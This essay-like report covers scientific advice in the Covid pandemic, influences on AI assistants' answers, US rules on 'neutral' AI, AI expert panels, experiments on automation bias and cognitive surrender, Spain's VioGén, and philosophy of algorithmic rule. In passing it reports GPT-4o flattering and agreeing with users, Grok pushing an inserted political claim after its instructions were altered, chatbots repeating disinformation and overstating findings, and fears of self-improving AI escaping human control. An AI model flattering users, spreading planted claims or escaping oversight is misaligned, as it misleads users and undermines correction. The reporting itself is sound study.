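By September 2020 British scientists were openly divided. On 20 September Boris Johnson, the prime minister, heard from four scientists on a video call. They included Sunetra Gupta of Oxford, who opposed another lockdown, and John Edmunds, a SAGE member who wanted tighter restrictions. The next day SAGE put a short lockdown first on its list of measures to consider. Johnson chose milder measures, and England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

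Gupta, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October. They proposed that people at low risk should return to normal life and build up immunity by catching the virus, while governments protected the old and the vulnerable. Schools and universities would teach in person. Ten days later, other researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. They called the plan a dangerous fallacy and argued that nobody could confine an uncontrolled epidemic to the young, that immunity might not last, and that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some places.

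Much of this was a disagreement about facts. To use invented figures, suppose that 12 million people are at high risk and that 3% of those who catch the virus die. If one in ten of the people at high risk catch it despite shielding, 36,000 will die, and if three in ten do, 108,000 will. The two groups were in effect arguing about how often shielding would fail, and evidence from care homes could help to answer that. They also disagreed about how long immunity would last, which would become clear with time. The prospect of a vaccine mattered too, because delaying infections saves more lives if a vaccine is coming soon. Britain gave its first vaccination on 8 December, but nobody could count on that in October.

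As with the two ministers and the school closures, people who agreed on the numbers would still disagree about values. If everyone accepted that the plan would lead to 36,000 deaths and spare the rest of the country a winter of restrictions, some people would support it and others would be appalled. Their views would depend partly on whether they thought it fair to ask the old to stay indoors so that the young could go out.

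Neither the Great Barrington Declaration nor the letter opposing it separated scientific claims from policy judgements. The declaration called its plan the most compassionate approach, which at least made a value explicit. The opposing letter, "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic: we need to act now", put a statement about evidence and a call for action under one title. Scientists who thought shielding would fail, but who also thought the restrictions too harsh, could not sign either document without endorsing a view they rejected.

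Both sides collected thousands of signatures, but by Goldman's arithmetic these were poor evidence, because each side's signatories had all read the same text and few had tested its claims for themselves. Anyone could sign the Great Barrington Declaration online, and journalists soon found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" on the list. In 2022 John Ioannidis compared the leading signatories and found plenty of highly cited scientists on both sides, but the memorandum's supporters had many more Twitter followers. By Collins and Evans's test, most signatories on either side counted only as citizens. The test doesn't help to choose between the authors, since both groups included epidemiologists, but it does point to people neither group had prominently consulted, such as care home managers. A manager would know better than most professors whether she could keep the virus out while her staff lived normally.

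Institutions also tried to settle who counted as a serious scientist. Four days after the declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the director of America's National Institutes of Health, called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a quick and devastating published rebuttal. In 2025 Bhattacharya became director of the same institutes. By then, the standing of the people who disagreed about shielding had changed much more than the evidence had.

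### How an AI assistant arrives at one answer

Anyone can now ask an AI assistant whether the Great Barrington Declaration was right and get a confident paragraph in a few seconds. Four things besides the user's wording shape that paragraph.

| Influence | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, which selects and filters the text; publishers, which can withhold theirs; anyone who publishes a great deal | Months |
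| Fine-tuning | The developer, and the people it pays to rate answers | Days to weeks |
| The developer's rules | The developer; a business that builds its own product on the model | Minutes |
| Retrieved sources | Search companies, which rank pages; the owners of those pages | Minutes to days |

A language model is trained on an enormous number of web pages, books and papers. If most of the text about a dispute favours one side, the model will tend to reproduce that side's view. Developers remove exact copies, but a thousand articles that paraphrase one press release can still look like a thousand separate opinions, much as Goldman's followers can.

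In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model towards answers preferred by human raters or by other models working from written principles. This stage largely determines whether an assistant takes a side, lists several views or declines to answer. Small changes can have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

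Developers also write standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and then published them. One person with access was able to change what a very large audience read about a disputed subject.

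Finally, many assistants search the web before they answer. This can correct old training data, but it passes control of the answer to whoever writes the pages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time when asked about them. Preferring official sources gives only partial protection. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, rewrote the page to call that statement not evidence-based. No new research had prompted the change, but an assistant that relied on the agency would have had a reason to change its answer.

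Readers of SAGE's minutes can see who attended, what they were unsure about and when they changed their minds, although the government published the first minutes only in late May 2020. Someone using an AI assistant sees one answer and perhaps some links. Even the developer often can't say which of the four influences produced a particular sentence.

Developers might try to solve the problem by having their models follow expert consensus. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that this doesn't solve it, because someone must still choose which consensus to follow. To know that its method for spotting misinformation is reliable, a company must already know which claims are false, and to know that, it needs a reliable method. Some claims, such as that the Sun is a star, are secure enough to escape this circle, but political disputes are seldom about them. Experts may also sign up to a consensus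 for practical reasons while keeping their doubts. This could easily have happened with SAGE's consensus view, which had to be ready for a minister by a deadline. The paper recommends treating AI as one intermediary among many, alongside journalists, teachers and others who check and contradict one another.

There is also a good case for the assistant. Johnson heard four scientists on one call, whereas an assistant can compare both declarations with hundreds of later studies, separate the factual disputes from the moral ones, and state each side's best argument as often as the user likes. This is close to what Pielke calls an honest broker, and it costs almost nothing. But users have to ask for it, or the developer has to make it the default. If neither happens, a user who asks only who was right will often get a verdict.

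Assistants can also overstate scientific findings when nobody is trying to influence them. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten language models summarise scientific papers and compared almost 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for conclusions broader than the study's own, such as "the drug is effective" where the paper said "the drug helped patients in this trial". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and a Llama model overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

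A later study, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, tested four assistants on news instead of research. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often missing, misleading or wrong sources. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are a poor guide to assistants in late 2026. The type of error that Peters and Chin-Yee measured is still worth checking for, because leaving "modestly" or "in the spring of 2020" out of a finding that school closures reduced infections changes the advice a minister receives.

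### Washington's rules on neutral AI

Governments can also influence the answers. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, which the order explains as not manipulating answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

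In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. New contracts for language models must include the two conditions. Suppliers must provide documents about the model and its acceptable use, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency can end a contract if the supplier doesn't comply.

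A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and the provisions on uncertainty and disclosure would improve an assistant under any administration. The neutrality condition is harder to defend as neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as dogma and the order's only examples come from one side of American politics. A later president could keep the wording and replace the examples. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers, and the government's preferences would then also affect people who never deal with a federal agency.

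### Who speaks for the science of AI

Governments have also tended to treat one kind of expert as sufficient for advice about AI itself. In a Mercatus Center essay, *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) objects that American officials were leaving AI policy to technologists. On the White House's advisory committee on AI, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. One congressman argued that legislators lacked the knowledge to write the rules and should leave them to an expert agency.

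Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, describes a task force that Congress set up to study whether the government should provide researchers with computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the task force was a response to an economic worry, that high costs kept everyone except the largest companies out of AI research. Its 104-page report had detailed plans for running such a service and two paragraphs on whether the problem existed. Mittelsteadt thinks it did not exist for most researchers. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still be right that the task force should have looked into it. He also accepts that the government badly needs more technical staff, since half of federal agencies reported that attempts to use AI had failed for lack of expertise.

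*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the British cabinet in November 2024 that AI could bring economic growth and a faster, more productive state. Vallance, by then science minister, introduced him. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, recalled real enthusiasm among ministers who had just discovered how hard governing was. A minister later spoke of savings of £45 billion a year. According to Dunn, those present did not discuss what such savings would involve, although Matt Clifford, another adviser, had warned months earlier that they would mean painfully rebuilding parts of the state.

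Hassabis had just won a Nobel Prize, and few people knew more about what AI could do. But someone who had run a benefits office would have had more relevant experience for judging how much money AI would save there. Hassabis's company also sells AI. Ministers therefore had good reason to ask someone without a stake to check the claim, though none of this means that he was wrong or insincere. Vallance had advised them on the virus through a committee that had subgroups and kept minutes.

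Two international bodies now try to provide something similar for AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries have nominated advisers. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Like SAGE, it summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States.

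These rules deal with some of the faults the Covid inquiry found in SAGE, especially recruitment through personal networks, but they can't remove the problem Jasanoff described. A panel that spends a chapter on loss of control over AI and a page on lost jobs influences what governments will worry about, even if every sentence is accurate.

In October 2026 Bengio took a position of his own, urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Pielke accepts open advocacy of this kind, but readers have to separate Bengio's role as the chair who sums up the evidence from his role as a campaigner who has decided what should be done about it. In November Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which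 people and organisations change will limit how fast its effects arrive. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

Their disagreement with Bengio is partly about the factual question of whether AI systems that begin to improve themselves will soon escape human control, or whether the world outside the laboratory will slow everything down. It is also about values, because people who agreed on the chance of a catastrophe could still differ over how large a chance is worth taking for better medicine. All four are computer scientists, and by Collins and Evans's test their authority is greatest on what the systems can do. Managers and economists have contributory expertise on how quickly a hospital or a ministry changes the way it works.

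A minister who can't judge the technical arguments could ask each side for predictions she can check herself within a year or two. The predictions should cover payrolls and hospital waiting lists as well as test scores, since both sides agree the scores will rise. This would help her least with Bengio's gravest concern, because nobody can build a record of predicting a catastrophe that can happen only once.

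## Experiments on how people follow machine advice, from 1999

A record of good predictions can show that an adviser deserves trust, but people don't always base their trust on that record. Since 1999, psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to advice from machines. Some found that people follow a machine's advice even when it contradicts the evidence in front of them, and others found that people stop using a machine that performs better than they do.

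### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers count two kinds of error as automation bias: following a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong (an error of commission), and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both in a simulated flying task. They compared errors of omission between people with and without a computer's help, but could count errors of commission only among those who had it.

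In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. A hundred times over eight sessions, an event such as a gauge entering its red zone required them to press a button. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, and said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

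Students with the computer aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

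The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So they relied on a machine that they believed missed almost one event in five. Skitka's explanation was that people avoid effort when they can, and that they slack off when they share a task with a computer much as they do with colleagues. In a later experiment, she and her colleagues found that students made fewer of both kinds of error if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy.

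Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other signs of fire were available, but Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84, because the aid helped with the 88 events that it got right. But the aid also caused a kind of mistake that hardly anyone made without it. According to the abstract, the students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

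### When people abandon the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In three of them, the task was to predict from application forms how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether their pay for a further round of forecasts would depend on the model's answers or a person's (their own, in most of the experiments).

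Before they chose, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw how a person's did, some saw both and some saw neither. The model's forecasts of a student's position were off by about 22 percentile points on average, compared with about 27 for people's forecasts. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of air passengers, even though human errors in that task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

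Dietvorst and colleagues traced this to a double standard. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one.

People who haven't yet seen a machine fail often prefer its advice to other people's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, see advice and then estimate again. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people, though the number was the same. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another adviser's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on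 the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

In these experiments, people showed no fixed attitude to algorithms in general. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of situations split about evenly. Once they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, while many others did not move at all.

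Whether people follow a machine's advice seems to depend most on how easily they can see its mistakes. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, so they could not miss an error. Skitka's students had to find the aid's errors themselves, on gauges they were too busy to watch. People are also more reluctant to give up their own judgement than a stranger's, especially if they consider themselves good at the task. The form of the decision matters too. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster in advance, whereas Skitka's students reacted to one prompt after another. An official might therefore vote against buying a system after reading about one of its blunders, but still approve its recommendations without checking them if her department bought it anyway.

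A minister who takes a machine's advice on an untried policy is closer to Skitka's students, because she may never learn that the advice was bad and so never lose confidence in the machine.

### Civil servants, the public and army cadets

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on the kind of advice public bodies receive. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. The 605 members of the public in the first experiment were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and neither were the 904 people in the second.

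The second experiment also tested whether stereotypes affected people's willingness to follow advice. Participants were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It would undermine human review, because a reviewer who accepts predictions that fit a stereotype and questions the others makes the outcome less fair, no matter how often she overrides the system.

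However, only ordinary citizens showed this pattern. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, and selective adherence did not appear. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because it relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no measurements from before the scandal for comparison.

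The civil servants, like the public, followed the algorithm's advice no more than they followed the expert's. This is evidence against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, but it doesn't show that they relied on either source to the right extent. It is also consistent with the claim that people give AI's answers the authority they once gave a specialist's.

In the armed forces, accepting a machine's wrong answer or rejecting its correct one can be fatal. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated identification of aircraft contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the opposite case of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's computer had identified the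 aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its answer.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice.

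Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their statistical model supports this. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching answers after advice from an AI was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Most respondents scored in the bottom third of the scale, so the drop to 16% is based on relatively few people. Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. Respondents had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

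Kahn and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right.

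The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. The young members of the public switched about equally often in both cases.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't separate its effect from that of other factors. The cadets took the test about three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. They were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. They also scored higher in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they did not adjust for country or date.

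Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds counted, which suggests that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because they counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice, but the count for the public includes 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed what the person already thought. For the same reason, the rates for wrong advice probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer.

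### Adopting a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer to a reasoning problem takes longer to check than a gauge does, and it comes with an explanation that may sound convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each tempt the reader into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

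Participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. Either way, it sounded confident and gave a short explanation.

The first of the three experiments tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those 121 answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14 (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15). Access also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

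Secondary accounts put the rate at which people accepted wrong answers at either 80% or 73%. Both figures come from the paper and cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People gave the chatbot's answer in 79.8% of these cases in the first experiment, and in 73.2% across all three experiments. Across all three, they overrode the chatbot and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

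Both figures cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, about half of the total. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, people in the first experiment adopted one about 42% of the time. Many would have made the same mistake anyway, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first. Accuracy fell by 14 points, so very roughly a third of the wrong answers people adopted replaced a right one.

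Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term goes a little further than their evidence, because they recorded people's answers but not how people reached them. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it persuasive would count as having surrendered. But results from the first experiment support their reading. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

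The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut the accuracy of people working alone from 47% to 33%. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when it was correct, well above the 47% for unhurried people working alone, but only 12% when it was wrong. Officials who have to advise on a crisis the same day can expect both effects.

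In the third experiment, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right. So people can become more discerning, although this group still followed most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback.

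### How accurate an AI has to be to help

The results of the first experiment are enough to estimate how accurate an AI must be before access to it helps people on average. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects hold and the AI is right a share *p* of the time, the average change is 25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 36.2%.

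An AI that is usually wrong could therefore still raise average accuracy, because people working alone got only 45.8% of these puzzles right on average. If participants had copied every answer, the AI would have needed to be 45.8% accurate for them to do as well as they did alone. They needed a less accurate AI than that to match their accuracy alone, partly because they overrode wrong answers more often than right ones.

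The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the AI at the same rate however often it failed, which is probably untrue. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. The calculation also assumes that the questions the AI gets wrong are no easier or harder for people than the rest, that its wrong answers are as tempting as the ones in the experiment, and that all mistakes do equal harm.

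The break-even point also depends on how well people do without the AI. In the third experiment, each person attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a rough baseline.

| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
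| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People given rewards and feedback did better in every condition, including when the AI was wrong. But they had also become much better at solving the puzzles alone, so a wrong AI lowered their performance by about 19 points and a right one raised it by only 17. A ministry with capable analysts therefore needs a more accurate AI than a ministry with weak ones, and it should compare the AI with its analysts' performance when they try hard.

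An AI whose accuracy is far above the break-even point can still cause mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose the AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. At the rates in the first experiment, people working alone would get 458 right, and people using the AI would get about 670 right. On balance, the AI would prevent about 227 mistakes and cause about 14. A manager who looked only at the total would see a large improvement.

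The 14 new mistakes would be hard to find. In the third experiment, people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence would not have shown which of the chatbot's answers to check. Colleagues who relied on the same AI would also be less likely to catch the mistakes.

In this example, the 14 mistakes the AI causes outweigh the ones it prevents only if they are, on average, more than about 16 times as harmful. That is unlikely for routine letters, but it could happen if the AI mostly prevents small errors and occasionally leads someone to overlook a fire.

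### Spain's VioGén system

The researchers in these experiments knew which advice was wrong because they had planted it, but a government that uses an AI every day usually doesn't know which advice is wrong. In 2007 Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be abused again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software uses the answers to assign one of five risk ratings, from negligible to extreme. The rating guides how much protection the woman receives. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that officers accepted the software's rating about 95% of the time.

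Officers who agree with the software 95% of the time could be relying on it too much or showing excellent judgement. In 1,000 cases, they would change 50 ratings. If the software is wrong in exactly those 50 cases, the officers correct every mistake and make none of their own. If it is wrong in 200 cases and the officers choose which 50 ratings to change at random, they change about 10 wrong ratings and 40 right ones, and leave about 190 mistakes uncorrected.

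VioGén's design makes its agreement rate even harder to interpret. Officers fill in the questionnaire from which the software calculates the rating. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have conveyed this in the answers, and can then agree with the result without deferring to it. Officers could also raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95% may include cases in which an officer thought the rating was too high.

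The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. That count doesn't settle the question either, because these are by far the most common ratings. If 85% of all women received them (an invented figure), a woman with a higher rating would still have been more than four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. Women with higher ratings also received more protection, which may have prevented some deaths, so the software may have been better at identifying the women in most danger than it appears from the count. The count also doesn't show whether an officer using her own judgement would have recognised the danger to the 55.

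To find out, the police could have officers in a random sample of cases record their own rating before seeing the software's. Where an officer then switched to the software's rating, investigators could check which of the two better matched what happened to the woman, allowing for the protection she received. If the officers' first ratings were usually better, they are relying on the software too much, but if the software's were, they were right to follow it.

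## Whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate, from 2003

Even if VioGén's ratings proved more accurate than the officers' own, that would not settle whether software should decide which women the police protect. A public decision must also be legitimate, meaning that people have some obligation to obey it even if they think it is wrong. Philosophers first argued about whether knowledge could make rule by human experts legitimate, and later applied the same arguments to machines.

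### Estlund and Brennan on rule by the knowledgeable

Epistocracy is government that distributes political power by knowledge. The American philosopher David Estlund, who named it, thinks the case for it usually takes this form:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others do.
3. Knowing more justifies having authority over people who know less.
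4. So the knowledgeable should rule.

Estlund accepts that there are correct answers and that some people know more of them, but he denies that this gives anyone authority. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that if being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else provided that Catholicism was true. If they were powerful enough, no one else would have to be convinced that it was.

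Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), had already given an argument of his own:

1. Political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable from every reasonable point of view.
2. Whichever group someone proposes as wiser, a reasonable person can doubt that it would rule more wisely.
3. So no group's superior wisdom can justify giving it more power.

For Estlund, a reasonable view can be mistaken but not crazy or vicious. He tests the argument on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people govern well, but educated people may also share some trait that cancels out the benefit. A government could correct for race, class and gender by giving the extra votes to a representative sample of the educated, but it could not correct for a bias that nobody can measure or has yet thought of. Estlund thinks it is reasonable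 to worry about such a bias because privileged groups have so often ruled badly, and a reasonable worry is enough to defeat the proposal.

The same doubt applies to an AI that a ministry proposes to put in charge. Its developers can test it for the biases they know about, but a citizen can reasonably suspect it has others.

Mulligan replies that such objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system, since someone could reasonably object to any of them. Estlund admits that his argument does not establish that everyone should have an equal vote. His argument even rules out the claim that victims of injustice deserve more votes because they understand injustice better. His best defence is that equal voting does not rank anyone as wiser than anyone else, so it needs less justification.

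Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, starts from the people on the receiving end of bad decisions. His argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust to force high-stakes decisions on people unless competent people make those decisions in a competent way.
2. Elections force such decisions on everyone, including children and people who voted for the losing side.
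3. Under universal suffrage, many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable.
4. So universal suffrage is unjust, and a vote restricted to competent citizens would be less so.

Brennan compares voters to a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway. He argues that nobody should enforce the verdict, even if it happens to be right or the same jurors judged every other case well. Similarly, a doctor wrongs a patient by letting a witchdoctor pick a drug from the letters in burning alphabet soup, even if the pick is correct.

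He agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but says he needs only the weaker claim that incompetence is a reason to withhold power. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because if an exam excluded 40% of voters, each remaining vote would count for two-thirds more, and those voters would have gained that power by knowing the answers.

Brennan also concedes that a voters' exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about what it should cover. He thinks it would still be the lesser injustice. In a draft chapter of his book *Against Democracy* (2016), published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians as *Return of the Philosopher King?*, he says the choice depends on which system would work better. He admits the evidence is insufficient because nobody has tried the most promising forms, such as giving an expert body a veto over democratic laws.

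If performance is what counts, a well-performing AI would have as good a claim to a share of power as a well-informed citizen. But much of policy has no known right answers to check against, so nobody could show that the AI performed better. A practical objection also applies to human experts and machines alike. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts' orders are useful to a citizen only if identifying and following the right expert is easier than judging the question herself. In a divided society, citizens may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones.

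### Danaher on opaque government

The Irish philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), adapted Estlund's argument to machines. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. This doesn't require a machine to seize power. A tax office is partly algocratic if software selects the people it audits, even if an official signs every letter. His argument is short:

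1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates this from the better-known worry that governments collect people's data without consent. A system could respect everyone's privacy and still be impossible to understand.

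Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is room, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need to understand more than this about a system that has power over them. Someone accused of evading tax should be able to examine the factors that led to the accusation, though she needn't follow every line of code.

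He gives three reasons to doubt that governments will provide such understanding. Companies and agencies have an interest in secrecy, programs that learn from data often can't show why they produced a result, and each new program depends on many others, much as in the patchworks Weizenbaum described.

Human government is hard to understand too, and few citizens could explain how officials chose whom to audit before computers. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts to interpret public decisions for them. He regards this as a compromise to escape if possible, and fears that algorithms will make those decisions even harder to understand. So he is best read as claiming that legitimacy is a matter of degree, and that a decision loses some of it as it becomes harder to understand and influence.

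One remedy would be to dismantle the systems. Danaher doubts this would work, because the technology that collects the data is now part of ordinary life. He also doubts it would be right. An understaffed tax office that gave up its software would lose money that public services need, and formulas predict some things better than experts. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' prejudices, but warns that programmers can build the same prejudices into the software.

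The other remedy is to accommodate the systems by finding ways for people to keep taking part. Danaher considers four:

- **Human review.** Reviewers can't check a system that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges must rely on those specialists, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm.
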